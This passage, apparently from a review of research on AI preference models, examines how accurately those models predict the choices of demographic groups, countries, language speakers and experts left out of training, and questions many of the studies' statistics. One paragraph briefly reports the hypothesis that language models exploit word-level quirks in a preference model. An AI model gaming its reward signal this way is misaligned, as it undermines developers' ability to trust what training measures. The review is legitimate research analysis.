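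Li and colleagues found statistically significant differences by religion and by location for eight of the nine models, and by gender for four. But their test treats all of a participant's pairs as independent, which makes the p-values too small. It also gives large groups more weight, so a significant result for religion could come from a modest difference between the 458 Christians and the 711 non-religious participants, even though the 16-point spread could come from a few people in another group.

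An audit can't show whether a group's score is low because the group was left out of training. That would require a second model trained with the group included, and for most public preference models nobody knows who the raters were. Several of the nine models were trained partly on UltraFeedback, a dataset rated by GPT-4 rather than by people.

Li and colleagues suggest that the choice of preference data makes a large difference. They compare RM-Mistral-7B and Eurus-RM-7B, which started from the same language model but were trained on different preference datasets. The spread by religion was 14.9 points for the first and 9.9 for the second. However, their results also include two models that were trained on the same preference data but started from different language models, and their spreads differed just as much, at 12.7 and 7.8 points by religion and 1.1 and 4.6 by gender. This weakens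 the argument because the raters were identical, so the starting model, the training method or noise must account for the differences. Li and colleagues also found that larger models tended to be fairer, but the largest, with 27 billion parameters, had both the smallest spread by age and the largest by religion.

PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so a group's agreement rate also depends on how difficult its questions were. Omar and colleagues avoided this problem when they tested AI judges on DICES-350, where every rater judged every conversation. But the groups were small, some with only seven members.

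In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o to answer controversial questions as a member of each group and had preference models score the answers. Answers written as a non-binary person averaged −6.02, compared with −5.57 for a man and −5.47 for a woman. Answers written as a non-religious person scored higher than those written as a follower of any religion. These differences may reflect bias in the preference models, but the models could also have scored a group's answers lower for their quality if GPT-4o wrote cruder or more stereotyped answers for that group.

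### Comparing scores with opinion polls

Elle (2025) used surveys to measure whose opinions preference models favor in *Reward Model Perspectives*. One source was OpinionQA, which contains Americans' answers to 493 questions from Pew Research Center polls. Seven preference models scored every possible answer to each question, and Elle converted the scores for each question into shares that add up to 100%. Each model then received an alignment score from 0 to 1 for each demographic group, which was higher the closer the model's shares were to the group's actual answers.

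The level of alignment depended mainly on the model. In a similar comparison with PRISM participants as a whole, it ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. The ranking of groups varied less. On OpinionQA, the average rank correlation between models was 0.67 across all groups. It was highest within income (0.91), political party (0.83) and age (0.80), but only 0.30 for ethnicity and 0.05 for citizenship. The models were closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education, and further from some religious groups and people with strong political views. Elle collected most of the data between July and September 2024, so the results describe an older generation of models.

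Part of this shared ranking may come from the way the measure treats disagreement. A model that gives all four answers to a question the same score has shares of 25% each. Its alignment is 0.83 with a group whose answers are spread 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% along the scale, but 0.57 with a group whose answers are spread 85%, 10%, 5% and 0%. The model appears to represent the divided group much better, even though it doesn't favor any answer. People with strong political views may rank low across many models simply because they answer alike, while the models' scores are spread out.

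Accuracy on individual choices tends in the opposite direction, because the highest possible accuracy is lower for a group whose members disagree. The same group could therefore look badly served in Li's audit and well served in Elle's, even if the preference models treated it the same as any other group. Neither audit adjusts for how much each group's members agree with one another.

### Where the findings conflict

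Lerner and colleagues found little benefit from training on the tested group, except for race, while Wang and colleagues found clearly larger errors when their model predicted averages for groups it hadn't seen. The difference may lie in how the two studies converted scores into predictions. Lerner and colleagues adjusted each classifier's cut-off, the score above which it gives one answer instead of the other, on data from the group they were about to test. If one group considers unequal treatment acceptable more often than another, but both would rank the comment pairs in the same order, this adjustment removes the difference, so leaving the group out appears not to worsen predictions. Wang and colleagues made no such adjustment, so their model's squared error would still increase if an unseen group were generally more or less ready to call texts offensive.

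Differences in how harshly groups judge responses often don't affect a preference model, because its predictions depend only on the difference between two scores. A group that judges every response more harshly but ranks them in the same order will make the same choices. Many of the group differences in research on offensiveness are differences in severity, which would disappear when people compare two responses. Groups that rank responses differently would still produce a gap. Lerner's 2.8 points for race come closer to measuring that gap, because the adjusted cut-offs had already removed differences in severity.

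The studies also differ on which attribute matters most. It is religion in Li's audit, race in Lerner's study, and age in HUMAINE's model rankings. Group size could explain much of the result for religion. The result for race concerns guesses about the average American, and no one has shown that it holds for people's own preferences. The evidence for age is more consistent, since the spread across age groups in Li's audit was also larger than the chance estimate. However, Lerner and colleagues found almost no benefit from matching the training raters by age. These findings could both be true if older and younger people differ more in how predictable they are, or in what they ask, than in which response they prefer. Recruiting more raters from the age group whose preferences are predicted less accurately would then do little to improve accuracy for that group.

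## Results when the excluded raters come from another country or language

Holding out a country is difficult because its people may differ in the language they write in, what they ask about and what they know, as well as in the answers they want. No study in this section leaves out each country's raters in turn and tests a preference model on them, though several come close. Wang and colleagues left out Brazil and Oceania in their D3CODE experiment but report no separate result for either.

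### Fine-tuning on a country's own raters

Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, built preference models for seven of the countries in PRISM. They left out the US and the UK, which they regard as representing majority opinion. In each country, they trained on data from 85% of the participants and tested on the other 15%, so every test rater was new. They started with the OpenAssistant project's general preference model, which was trained on other data, and fine-tuned a separate copy for each country. They then did the same with a larger general model, the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3.

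The table shows the share of test raters' choices that each model predicted. The SCPO column is for the researchers' own training method.

| Country | OpenAssistant, general | Fine-tuned on the country | SCPO | Tülu 3, general | Fine-tuned on the country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 59.6% | 59.9% | 60.3% | 66.2% | 65.0% |
| Canada | 60.4% | 63.6% | 66.1% | 68.8% | 69.6% |
| Chile | 54.5% | 60.0% | 59.9% | 63.6% | 63.6% |
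| Israel | 63.0% | 66.0% | 67.8% | 62.7% | 62.5% |
| Mexico | 51.6% | 60.9% | 63.4% | 51.6% | 52.2% |
| New Zealand | 56.6% | 62.6% | 62.3% | 61.6% | 65.7% |
| South Africa | 64.1% | 61.8% | 64.2% | 63.4% | 61.5% |
| Average | 58.6% | 62.1% | 63.4% | 62.6% | 62.9% |

Fine-tuning the OpenAssistant model on a country's own raters raised accuracy by 3.6 points on average. This gain doesn't isolate the effect of holding out a country, because the original model wasn't trained on anyone in PRISM. Fine-tuning on Chileans teaches a model what Chileans like, but also what PRISM's prompts and responses look like and which responses people anywhere tend to score highly. To separate these effects, researchers would need a model fine-tuned on the same amount of PRISM data from other countries. Oh and colleagues report no such model, since every fine-tuned model in their comparisons was trained on raters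 from the country it was tested on.

Much of the gain probably comes from learning the dataset. When Bose and colleagues fitted a preference model to a random half of PRISM's participants, without matching by country, accuracy on the other half rose by 3.7 points. They started from a different model, so the near-identical size of the gain may be a coincidence, but the result shows that PRISM data can produce a gain this large without being selected for the test raters' nationality.

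The Tülu results also suggest that learning national tastes adds less than 3.6 points of accuracy. Without fine-tuning on PRISM, Tülu 3 was slightly more accurate than the country-specific versions of the smaller model. A stronger general model should still lack national tastes, so if learning them added 3.6 points, fine-tuning should have improved Tülu 3 by about that much. It added only 0.3 points, though this may underestimate the effect of national tastes if fine-tuning worked less well on the larger model.

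Mexico is the exception, because both general models did hardly better than chance there and fine-tuning the smaller one added 9.3 points. But the reported percentages imply that the Mexican test set had only about 122 pairs, of which the general model got 63 right and the fine-tuned model about 74. If fine-tuning changed the model's choice on 30% of the pairs, the standard error of the gain is 4.9 points, so the gain is just under two standard errors. Correcting for clustering by rater would increase the standard error. PRISM includes 61 residents of Israel, 15% of whom is about nine people, and the Mexican test group is probably a similar size. The paper's margins, such as ±1.5 points for Mexico, come from three training runs scored on the same test raters, so they don't measure how much the result would change with different Mexican raters.

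South Africa's loss of 2.3 points amounts to about six pairs. A similar loss appeared with Tülu 3 (1.9 points), but this is weak confirmation because the test raters were the same. A few South African raters whose tastes differed from those of the training participants could have caused both losses.

Each of the seven fine-tuned models could be scored on the test raters from the other six countries, which would require no more training. If the Chilean model predicts Mexican raters' preferences as well as the Mexican model does, fine-tuning has mostly taught the models about PRISM in general rather than about their particular countries. Averaging over all seven countries would cancel out differences in how predictable each country's raters are, as in the calculation with Lerner's classifiers.

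### Filtering and weighting

Steerable cultural preference optimization (SCPO) changes which of a country's preference pairs the model learns from and how much each pair counts. It uses the general model as a reference for mainstream preferences.

The first step filters the training data. For each pair, the general model estimates the probability that the rater's preferred response would win, and SCPO keeps the pair only if this probability is below a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 keeps only pairs where the general model predicts the opposite of the rater's choice, about 41% of the data. The version that reached 63.4% uses a threshold of 0.7, which also keeps pairs where the model predicts the rater's choice with low confidence, for a total of 58%.

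The second step gives less weight to pairs on which the general model disagrees strongly:

weight = min(1, e^((r(A) − r(B)) / β))

Here A is the response that the rater preferred, B is the other one, r is the general model's score, and β controls how fast the weight falls. With β = 1, a pair has a weight of 0.37 if the general model scored A one point below B, and 0.05 if it scored A three points below. Oh and colleagues reason that a small disagreement is more likely to reflect a subtle cultural difference, while a large one is more likely to be an error. Some of their examples fit this. In one of the most divergent responses, an answer about slicing a cheesecake runs on into program code. But if a country's raters have a strong preference that the general model doesn't capture, the formula suppresses that preference too.

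The two steps depend on each other. Filtering alone reduced average accuracy to 46.9%, below chance, because a model trained only on its own mistakes learns to reverse its judgments. Weighting alone gave 61.1%, slightly less than ordinary fine-tuning. To check whether the combined method succeeded merely by using less data, the researchers applied the same weights to a random 58% of the pairs. That gave 60.3%, compared with 63.7% for the filtered pairs, so the selection seems to matter.

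The advantage over ordinary fine-tuning is 1.3 points, which may be an overestimate. The researchers tried nine thresholds and chose the best, 0.7, apparently by comparing results on the test raters, since they describe only a training set and a test set. In that comparison, accuracy for Mexico fell from 68.9% to 58.2% as the threshold rose from 0.6 to 0.8, another sign that the Mexican figures are unstable. With Tülu 3, the tuned method reached only 61.8%, less than the general model without fine-tuning.

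The researchers also compared the models' scores with national survey answers from GlobalOpinionQA. Average similarity rose from 83.0 to 89.7 on a 100-point scale, but this covers only four countries, chosen because SCPO had done best there on PRISM. Australia's similarity fell slightly, while Chile, Mexico and Canada each rose by about nine points to about 92. Such similar gains in three very different countries suggest a change common to the fine-tuned models, such as a more even spread of scores over the possible answers. Scoring Chile's model against Canada's answers would show whether the gain depends on the country.

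### Why disagreement with the general model is not a measure of culture

Oh and colleagues also report accuracy for each country on the test pairs where the general model disagreed with the rater, which they call "true country-specific" preferences. The general model scores zero on these pairs by construction. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 27.4%, and filtering alone reached 63.0%.

A rater who disagrees with the general model may also disagree with most people in their country. Suppose 70% of a country's people would choose the same response in each of 100 pairs. The general model ranks the majority's choice first in 80 pairs and second in the other 20. One person then judges each pair, as in PRISM.

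| | Pairs | Rater disagrees with the general model |
|---|---|---|
| General model matches the country's majority | 80 | 24 (30% of 80) |
| General model contradicts the country's majority | 20 | 14 (70% of 20) |
| Total | 100 | 38 |

Of the 38 pairs in the subset, 24 are there because the rater held a minority view within the country or clicked the wrong button. Only the other 14 reflect a difference between the country's majority and the general model. A perfect model of the country's majority would be right on 70% of all the pairs but only 37% of the subset, while a model that reversed every judgment of the general model would score 38% overall and 100% on the subset. A high score on the subset therefore suggests that a model is not predicting the majority's preferences well. Even if the country had no distinctive preferences, the subset would contain 30 pairs.

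The researchers partly acknowledge this, saying that disagreements may reflect inconsistent annotation, that the subset shouldn't be taken to capture authentic cultural values, and that higher accuracy on it isn't necessarily better. In one of their examples, a South African asked how many countries use the death penalty and preferred an answer that gave a number to one that said a precise number was difficult to provide. The general model scored the other answer higher, so the pair counts as country-specific, but people in most countries would probably make the same choice as the South African. Finding real national differences requires several raters per pair from each country.

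### Country-specific models that resemble one another

*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) takes its country data from the Integrated Values Survey, which has answers from nationally representative samples in 92 countries, 156,658 people in all. The researchers selected 100 respondents from each of 20 countries and kept the questions about what people ought to do or value. They had language models turn each person's answers into everyday dilemmas with two pieces of advice, one that fits the person's values and one that doesn't. This produced about 500,000 synthetic preference pairs, all in English.

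The researchers then used direct preference optimization to train separate versions of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They tested the models with a different framework, GLOBE, which describes societies on nine dimensions such as assertiveness and the acceptance of unequal power. Each model answered 900 dilemmas, an AI judge placed the answers on a scale from 1 to 7, and the researchers compared the averages with the country's GLOBE scores. The average error fell by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India). People from three of the countries also compared their country's new model with the original. They found the new model's answers more typical of their country's values 72% of the time in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, though the Brazilian result was not significantly different from chance. This comparison used the 36 dilemmas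 on which the two models' scores differed most, so the preference would probably be weaker on ordinary questions.

The adapted models nevertheless ended up close together, keeping only about 18% of the variation between the five countries' real profiles. Errors can shrink even when the models stay this similar. Suppose two countries score 3 and 5 on some dimension and the original model scores 6. If training moves one model to 4.8 and the other to 5.2, the average error halves from 2 points to 1, even though the models are only 0.4 points apart and the countries are 2 points apart. Most of the improvement in this example comes from a shift that both models share, and either model would serve the other country nearly as well.

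The loss of variation seems to happen in training. A simple classifier identified which of the five countries a respondent came from with 89% accuracy using the survey answers and 78% using the synthetic preferences, compared with 20% for guessing. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate the preferred answers instead of contrasting them with the rejected ones, kept 30% of the variation.

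As a control, Agarwal and colleagues trained another model for India on the same number of synthetic pairs, based on a public collection of invented personas instead of survey answers. It reduced the error by 7.0%, compared with 18.1% for the survey-based pairs, so more than a third of that improvement didn't depend on the survey. Training on Brazilians' survey answers and testing against India's profile would be a stricter control, because the two datasets would then differ only in the country. The study doesn't report that comparison, and it holds no country out. It also trained language models directly, so it doesn't measure how well a preference model predicts anyone's choices.

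### Changing the language without changing the raters

PRISM's data is in English even for Chile, Mexico and Israel, so unfamiliar languages can't explain the SCPO results. But people who hold long conversations with a chatbot in English may not be typical of their country, and Oh and colleagues warn against assuming that their models would predict preferences in Spanish or Hebrew.

*M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2025) varied the language instead, using 2,870 preference instances in 23 languages that cover chat, safety, reasoning and translation. The paper found that preference models were significantly less accurate outside English and that a model's preferences could change substantially from one language to the next. Models did better in languages with more available data and when the translations were better.

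These results concern language comprehension, not agreement with foreign raters. The benchmark is a machine translation of RewardBench, an English test, so the correct answer to a Turkish item comes from the English original and not from Turkish raters. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 translated pairs of responses, and most Japanese readers would reverse 100 of the original labels. A preference model that always agreed with the Japanese majority would score 90%, while one that applied the English labels in every language would score 100% and look like the better model for Japan.

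A drop on translated pairs is still a useful warning. If a model recognizes the better answer in English but not in Turkish, it will probably also do badly with Turkish raters, whatever their tastes. But we can't infer anything about those tastes from the absence of a drop.

An earlier study, *Reuse Your Rewards* (Wu, Balashankar and colleagues, 2024), trained preference models in one language and used them in another, so the language and the raters changed together. It had human ratings of summaries in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese, and human comparisons of chat responses in English, Spanish and Russian. Because people judged the texts in each language separately, testing the English model on Spanish comparisons is close to a held-out test. The important difference is that each model learned from one language instead of all but one.

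The models usually beat simple baselines on languages they hadn't been trained on, but not by much. The chat models sometimes did worse than always picking the longer response or always picking the shorter one. Wu and colleagues attribute some of this to the task being subjective, since accuracy on summaries was close to the rate at which human raters agreed. The chat training data had 22,076 English comparisons but only 2,627 Russian ones, so comparing the English and Russian models on Russian data partly measures the effect of having eight times as many examples. The Russian test set had 135 pairs, which gives a margin of error of about eight points.

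Despite this modest accuracy, the preference models were useful for improving language models. Human judges preferred a language model improved with a foreign-language preference model to the original in up to about 70% of cases. Sometimes the foreign preference model even worked better than one trained in the target language. The researchers suggest that a language model can exploit quirks that a preference model has learned about particular words, and that this is harder when the preference model learned them in another language. The evidence for this is thin, because a formula that only counts words explained almost as much of the variation in scores when a preference model was used in another language (63%) as when it was used in its own (65%).

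Languages whose preference models were more accurate on a target language did not reliably produce better language models for it, with a rank correlation of only 0.1. An accuracy loss in a leave-one-language-out test may therefore be a poor guide to how much worse the final AI system will be. The models were small by current standards, and the tasks were mostly about general quality. The researchers assume that a good English answer is still good when translated into Spanish, and they expect less transfer on tasks that depend on culture.

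Bilingual raters would help separate the effect of language from the effect of population. In a hypothetical example, a model trained on Americans writing in English predicts 70% of new Americans' choices. It predicts 66% of bilingual Mexicans' choices when they judge the pairs in English, and 61% when the same people judge the same pairs in Spanish. About 4 points of the drop are then associated with the change of raters and 5 with the change of language. Comparing the raters' own choices in the two languages would show whether some of those 5 points could reflect a real change in what people prefer when they read in Spanish.

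### Tests of cultural knowledge

Other benchmarks test whether a preference model can recognize what is appropriate in a given culture. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents one called CARB. It covers ten cultures, each represented by a language, and tests everyday knowledge, values, safety and the use of idioms. For each of 8,576 prompts, the preference model must pick the best of four responses, so guessing scores 25%. The best model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 prompted to act as a judge, scored 76.5%, and the best conventional preference model scored 73.0%.

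The researchers produced the correct answers by giving a strong language model the right cultural reference material, so these answers again don't come from local raters' choices. They produced the wrong answers by giving models material that didn't match. Annotators checked 200 items per culture and approved most of them. A model can thus do well if it has learned the reference facts. Values were the hardest area, and a single correct answer makes the least sense there because the prompts come from the World Values Survey, whose questions regularly divide people within a country. A model that has learned about these divisions gets no credit for it.

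Zhang, Chen and colleagues also edited responses about Arabic, Chinese and Spanish culture. They either changed the central cultural fact or left it intact and made a superficial change, such as rephrasing the response, switching its language or deleting the name of the culture. The best models' scores changed mainly when the fact changed, while weaker models' scores were more sensitive to the superficial edits. A weaker model may therefore reward answers that mention Chinese culture without predicting Chinese raters' preferences any better.

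Across 17 preference models, CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variation in how well the models improved language models on three tests of cultural ability, while scores on the translated M-RewardBench explained less than 10%. Like CARB, those tests dealt with cultural knowledge, so the finding mostly confirms that a translated general benchmark doesn't measure it.

In *CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025), native speakers rated responses to 3,490 questions in Chinese, Arabic and Japanese. Training language models on these ratings improved their answers to cultural questions more than training on general preference datasets three to 17 times as large. However, only nine people did most of the rating, so the data can't represent three populations. When additional native speakers rated some of the same responses, their scores correlated at about 0.9 with the first group's. This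 agreement is very high compared with that of the InstructGPT labelers, who disagreed on more than a quarter of their choices. Japanese people seem to disagree much less about correct etiquette in Japan than about which of two chatbot answers is better, so success on cultural questions is limited evidence about success in predicting general preferences.

An experiment in *CARE* helps separate the effect of topics from the effect of raters. Guo and colleagues trained a Llama model on 675 Chinese-language pairs that were all about Chinese culture, all about foreign cultures, or half and half, and did the same with 547 Arabic-language pairs. In both languages, the mixture gave the best results on questions about the local culture. The same pool of native speakers supplied the judgments in every condition, so the conditions differed in the subject of the questions. A model trained without a country's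 raters may also lack that country's topics, and better prompts could repair some of the resulting loss.

*CRISP* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent preference model that specializes in cultural norms and was trained on scenarios from 19 cultures. In tests, the model chose the best of 16 responses. On the paper's own test, its choices averaged 3.92 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.83 for the best general preference model and 3.60 for random choice. An AI evaluator, not local raters, graded both the training responses and this test, so the model may partly have learned the evaluator's scoring tendencies. On a separate benchmark, CultureForest, its choices scored 60.2, compared with 56.9 for random choice. All seven general preference models did worse than random choice there, which suggests that the qualities they favor can work against cultural fit. But Yuan and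 colleagues restricted CultureForest to cultures in the training data, removing the items that would have shown whether the model works for cultures it was not trained on.

### Predicting survey answers in countries absent from training

The study that most clearly leaves countries out is *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2025). It trained language models to predict what share of a country's people chose each answer to a World Values Survey question, given the country's name and the question. The training data covered 46 countries and 150 questions. The test countries were eight in Africa and 11 with medium GDP, with Nigeria and Morocco in both test lists. The researchers chose their settings using only the training countries.

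In half of the tests on new countries, the model had already been trained on answers to the same question from people in the 46 training countries. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. As a control, the researchers replaced the country's name in the prompt with the name of a randomly chosen country.

| Test countries | Country in training | Question in training | Before training | After training, random country named | After training, right country named |
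|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training countries | Yes | No | 0.585 | 0.756 | 0.777 |
| Africa | No | Yes | 0.650 | 0.826 | 0.881 |
| Medium GDP | No | Yes | 0.657 | 0.833 | 0.890 |
| Africa | No | No | 0.589 | 0.751 | 0.783 |
| Medium GDP | No | No | 0.584 | 0.764 | 0.784 |

On new questions, this model did as well for countries it had never trained on (0.783 and 0.784) as for the training countries (0.777). Its performance fell by about 0.1 on new questions but apparently not at all for new countries. The other Llama model and two Vicuna models show the same pattern. Three distilled Qwen models also did no worse for new countries, but they did not consistently do better on familiar questions. A second measure, which accounts for how far apart the answers are on the scale, gives a slightly less favorable result for Africa in the Llama and Vicuna models.

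For African countries and familiar questions, training raised similarity by 0.231, but 0.176 of that remained in the control, where the prompt named the wrong country, so about three quarters of the improvement came from learning how people in general answer these questions. On new questions, naming the right country added only 0.02 to 0.03. Cao and colleagues also found that all their models' predictions varied less between countries than the real answers did, the same flattening seen in *PLURAL*.

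The comparison between familiar and new countries involves different people, and the researchers didn't train a second model with the new countries included. Before the survey training, the models had also probably been trained on a good deal of text about Nigeria or Peru, and the prompt specified the country. An ordinary preference model receives only a prompt and a response, so even with the same background knowledge, it would have no way to determine when to apply it.

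## Results when the excluded raters are experts

When a preference model trained without experts predicts their choices badly, the experts can sometimes show that the other raters chose wrongly. For example, if lay raters prefer a well-written medical answer that contains a dangerous dose and physicians reject it, the training labels are wrong, and correcting them would help every user. If the excluded raters were Brazilians, nobody would take the model's bad predictions as evidence that the Brazilians chose wrongly. Two groups that disagree about which poem is better may just have different standards.

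In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) ties the choice of raters to the purpose of their ratings. When ratings serve as evidence about a fact, developers should pick people qualified to judge it, and agreement among them is a good sign. When ratings count because the raters represent the public, developers need a random or representative sample and shouldn't expect much agreement. A preference model that can't predict experts' ratings may therefore be a poor guide to facts, and one that predicts only experts' ratings may be a poor guide to what the public wants.

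### Errors and differences in standards

*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) gives a legal example that anyone could check, in which two answers disagree about whether the Australian state of Victoria protects people against double jeopardy. The answer that says it doesn't is wrong, however many raters prefer it. AI judges labeled this dataset, so it can't show how often lay people and lawyers would disagree.

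Literary quality has no such check. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), 28 writers, nearly all from graduate creative-writing programs, competed with three language models at imitating famous authors. The writers and 131 lay people then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. When the models worked only from a prompt with examples, the writers preferred the human passage in 82.7% of cases, while the lay judges preferred the AI's writing. The lay judges mostly mentioned flow and clarity, whereas the writers discussed narrative voice, imagery and syntax. Neither group was wrong, although the writers may have favored the human passages because people with the same training wrote them.

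The disagreement between writers and lay judges also depended on the passages. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of individual authors, the writers preferred the AI's passages 62% of the time, and the lay judges still preferred them. A test on held-out writers could show a large gap for passages generated without fine-tuning and almost none for passages generated with it, even if the writers' standards stayed the same.

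Researchers and general users differed in how they voted on answers with irrelevant citations. In *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected over 20,000 votes from researchers who compared AI answers to questions about scientific literature. They extended the Bradley-Terry model to estimate how an answer's citations affect its score. Citations that supported the answer's claims had a coefficient of 0.155, and irrelevant or contradicting ones had a coefficient of −0.154. On Search Arena, a platform for general users, the coefficients were 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. A preference model trained on those users' votes would learn to reward irrelevant citations. The two platforms had different questions and answers, so expertise may not explain the whole difference. To check whether general users were wrong by their own standards, one could show them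 what the cited papers say and see whether they change their votes.

An expert's preference doesn't always correct a factual error, even where facts matter most. In *MedArena* (2026), clinicians compared answers to their own medical questions and cited depth, detail and clarity more often than factual accuracy as reasons for their choices. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared 26,804 blinded choices by clinicians with clinicians' ratings of accuracy and harmlessness, and concluded that preference is a poor proxy for safety. A model could therefore predict physicians' choices well and still reward unsafe answers. Asking physicians about accuracy separately would avoid this, and Coyne recommends splitting ratings into dimensions for similar reasons.

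Some training methods treat all disagreement as error. *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) estimates an expertise score for each rater and models each label as a mixture of the right answer and a random guess. On three text-classification datasets whose raters varied widely in reliability, this beat the best competing method by 2.9 points on average. In one dataset, individual raters' agreement with the reference labels ranged from 9% to 100%. The method makes sense when there is a right answer, but with literary preferences and mostly lay raters, it could treat the trained writers' labels as random guesses.

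### Experts and crowdworkers on the same pairs

In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) compared the two kinds of rater in MultiPref, where two experts and two crowdworkers judged each of 10,461 pairs of responses. The experts have a graduate degree in the relevant field. Jha's main analysis covers only the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other, because two raters who disagree have no majority. The experts and crowdworkers gave different answers on 23.6% of these pairs. They chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the pairs, and one group called a tie on the other 14.4%. Across all 10,461 pairs, the share with opposite winners ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on the rule for resolving split votes.

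These figures don't establish that expertise causes the disagreement, because any two small panels will sometimes disagree. Suppose 80% of experts and 80% of crowdworkers prefer response A on every pair. Two experts will both choose A 64% of the time and both choose B 4% of the time, as will two crowdworkers. When each panel is unanimous, the panels will choose opposite winners 11% of the time, slightly more often than Jha found, even though the two groups have the same preferences.

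Jha's second dataset, MT-Bench, strengthens this doubt. It has ratings from the benchmark's own authors and from recruited experts, but none from crowdworkers. On the 246 items where each group was unanimous, the two groups gave different answers on 30.5% and chose opposite winners on 8.5%.

MultiPref allows a simple random-group control, which Jha doesn't report. When the four raters split two to two, the two experts would agree with each other a third of the time by chance. If they agree clearly more often than that, experts and crowdworkers have different preferences.

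Jha also asked three openly available language models to judge 2,500 pairs each, and all three agreed more with the crowdworkers.

| AI judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowdworkers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 points |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 points |

How often an AI judge agrees with people therefore depends partly on which people the developer hired. But the table covers only pairs on which the judge gave the same answer in both presentation orders. When Jha included all pairs, the differences shrank to between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and two of the three confidence intervals touched zero. Presentation order had a much larger effect. Swapping the responses reversed the judges' choices on 24% to 45% of pairs.

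### Why the ranking of models stayed the same

Jha ranked the six language models in MultiPref by how often they won, first with the experts' labels and then with the crowdworkers'. The two rankings were identical, and so were the two rankings of the six models in MT-Bench.

Individual labels can change without affecting a ranking because many of the changes cancel out. Suppose crowdworkers prefer a model's response in 600 of 1,000 comparisons. Experts reverse 92 of the 1,000 labels, turning 50 wins into losses and 42 losses into wins. The model's win rate falls only from 60% to 59.2%. It would fall much further if the experts reversed labels for one consistent reason, such as disliking the model's long answers.

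A small shift in win rates is more likely to change the ranking when the models are close together. In MultiPref, switching from crowdworkers to experts moved the models' win rates by up to 2.8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. The gaps between neighboring models in the ranking were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. Jha estimates that the closest two had a 38% chance of swapping ranks. For models spread evenly over the same range of win rates, the estimated chance of at least one change in the ranking is 28% with six models, 86% with ten and over 99.9% with twenty.

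Jha trusts these estimates partly because resampling the real data also gives 28% for six models. But the real models aren't evenly spread, and the same calculation with their actual gaps gives about 60%, so the match looks like a coincidence. The 86% is therefore a rough figure. Some of the shifts in win rates must also be sampling noise, which would appear with any two sets of raters. The general point still holds, because adding models to a leaderboard makes the gaps between them smaller.

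Jha conjectures that preference models, because they learn from individual labels, pick up disagreement that doesn't show in a stable ranking. That depends on whether the disagreement is consistent. Like ranking, training averages over thousands of comparisons, so random reversals would mostly make the model less confident. But if experts always penalize unsupported claims and crowdworkers don't, a model trained on expert labels would learn different preferences from one trained on crowdworker labels.

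### How disagreement among experts lowers the ceiling

The two experts who judged each MultiPref pair disagreed 50.1% of the time. If a tie counts as a third possible answer, the highest accuracy a model could reach in predicting an individual expert's answer is somewhere between 50% and 67%. It would be 67% if, on every pair, two thirds of experts gave the same answer and the rest split evenly between the other two answers. A model with 60% accuracy could therefore be close to the best possible.

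A low ceiling on agreement might also explain why the AI judges agreed less with the experts than with the crowdworkers. If crowdworkers agree more with one another, they are easier to match, even for a judge that doesn't favor their tastes. Jha considered a similar explanation, that noise in the labels weakened the judges' agreement with experts, but withdrew it because the most consistent judges favored the crowd's tastes least. That pattern disappears when the analysis includes all pairs, and three judges are too few to establish it.

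Experts don't always disagree this much. When Zhao and colleagues gave 400 of the SciArena comparisons to a second researcher with a similar background, the second vote matched the first 82% of the time. The best AI judge they tested, OpenAI's o3, matched researchers' votes 65.1% of the time, so disagreement among the researchers probably doesn't explain most of its errors.

### Experts, crowdworkers and AI judges on empathy

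*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared how three experts, crowdworkers and three AI models judged 200 conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another offered support. They answered questions such as whether the supporter had validated the other person's emotions. The paper measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Across 21 questions, the median kappa was 0.58 between two experts, 0.33 between crowdworkers and experts, and 0.60 between Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and experts.

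Kumar and colleagues compared Gemini with the median of the three experts' ratings, which is less noisy than one expert's ratings and therefore easier to match. Gemini's 0.60 therefore doesn't mean that it was as reliable as an expert. Comparing each expert with the average of the other two would be a fairer benchmark. The crowdworkers had the same advantage and still reached only 0.33.

Crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions, so some of the disagreement was about how strictly to rate. That wouldn't affect choices between two responses, but other disagreements could. In one set of conversations, some responses were dismissive according to the experts' median rating. For 48% of those, at least one crowdworker thought the supporter had validated the person's emotions or shown understanding, while no two experts disagreed in that way.

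It's less clear that the experts were right about how the support felt. The people who received the support also answered six questions about this, and their ratings agreed more with the crowdworkers' (0.33) than with the experts' (0.11). Kumar and colleagues caution that recipients and crowdworkers may both have rated generously out of politeness, which would overstate how much they agree. If the result holds, though, a model trained only on experts' ratings could be worse at predicting what comforts people. The study didn't train a preference model or hold out a group of raters.

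### How well general preference models predict experts

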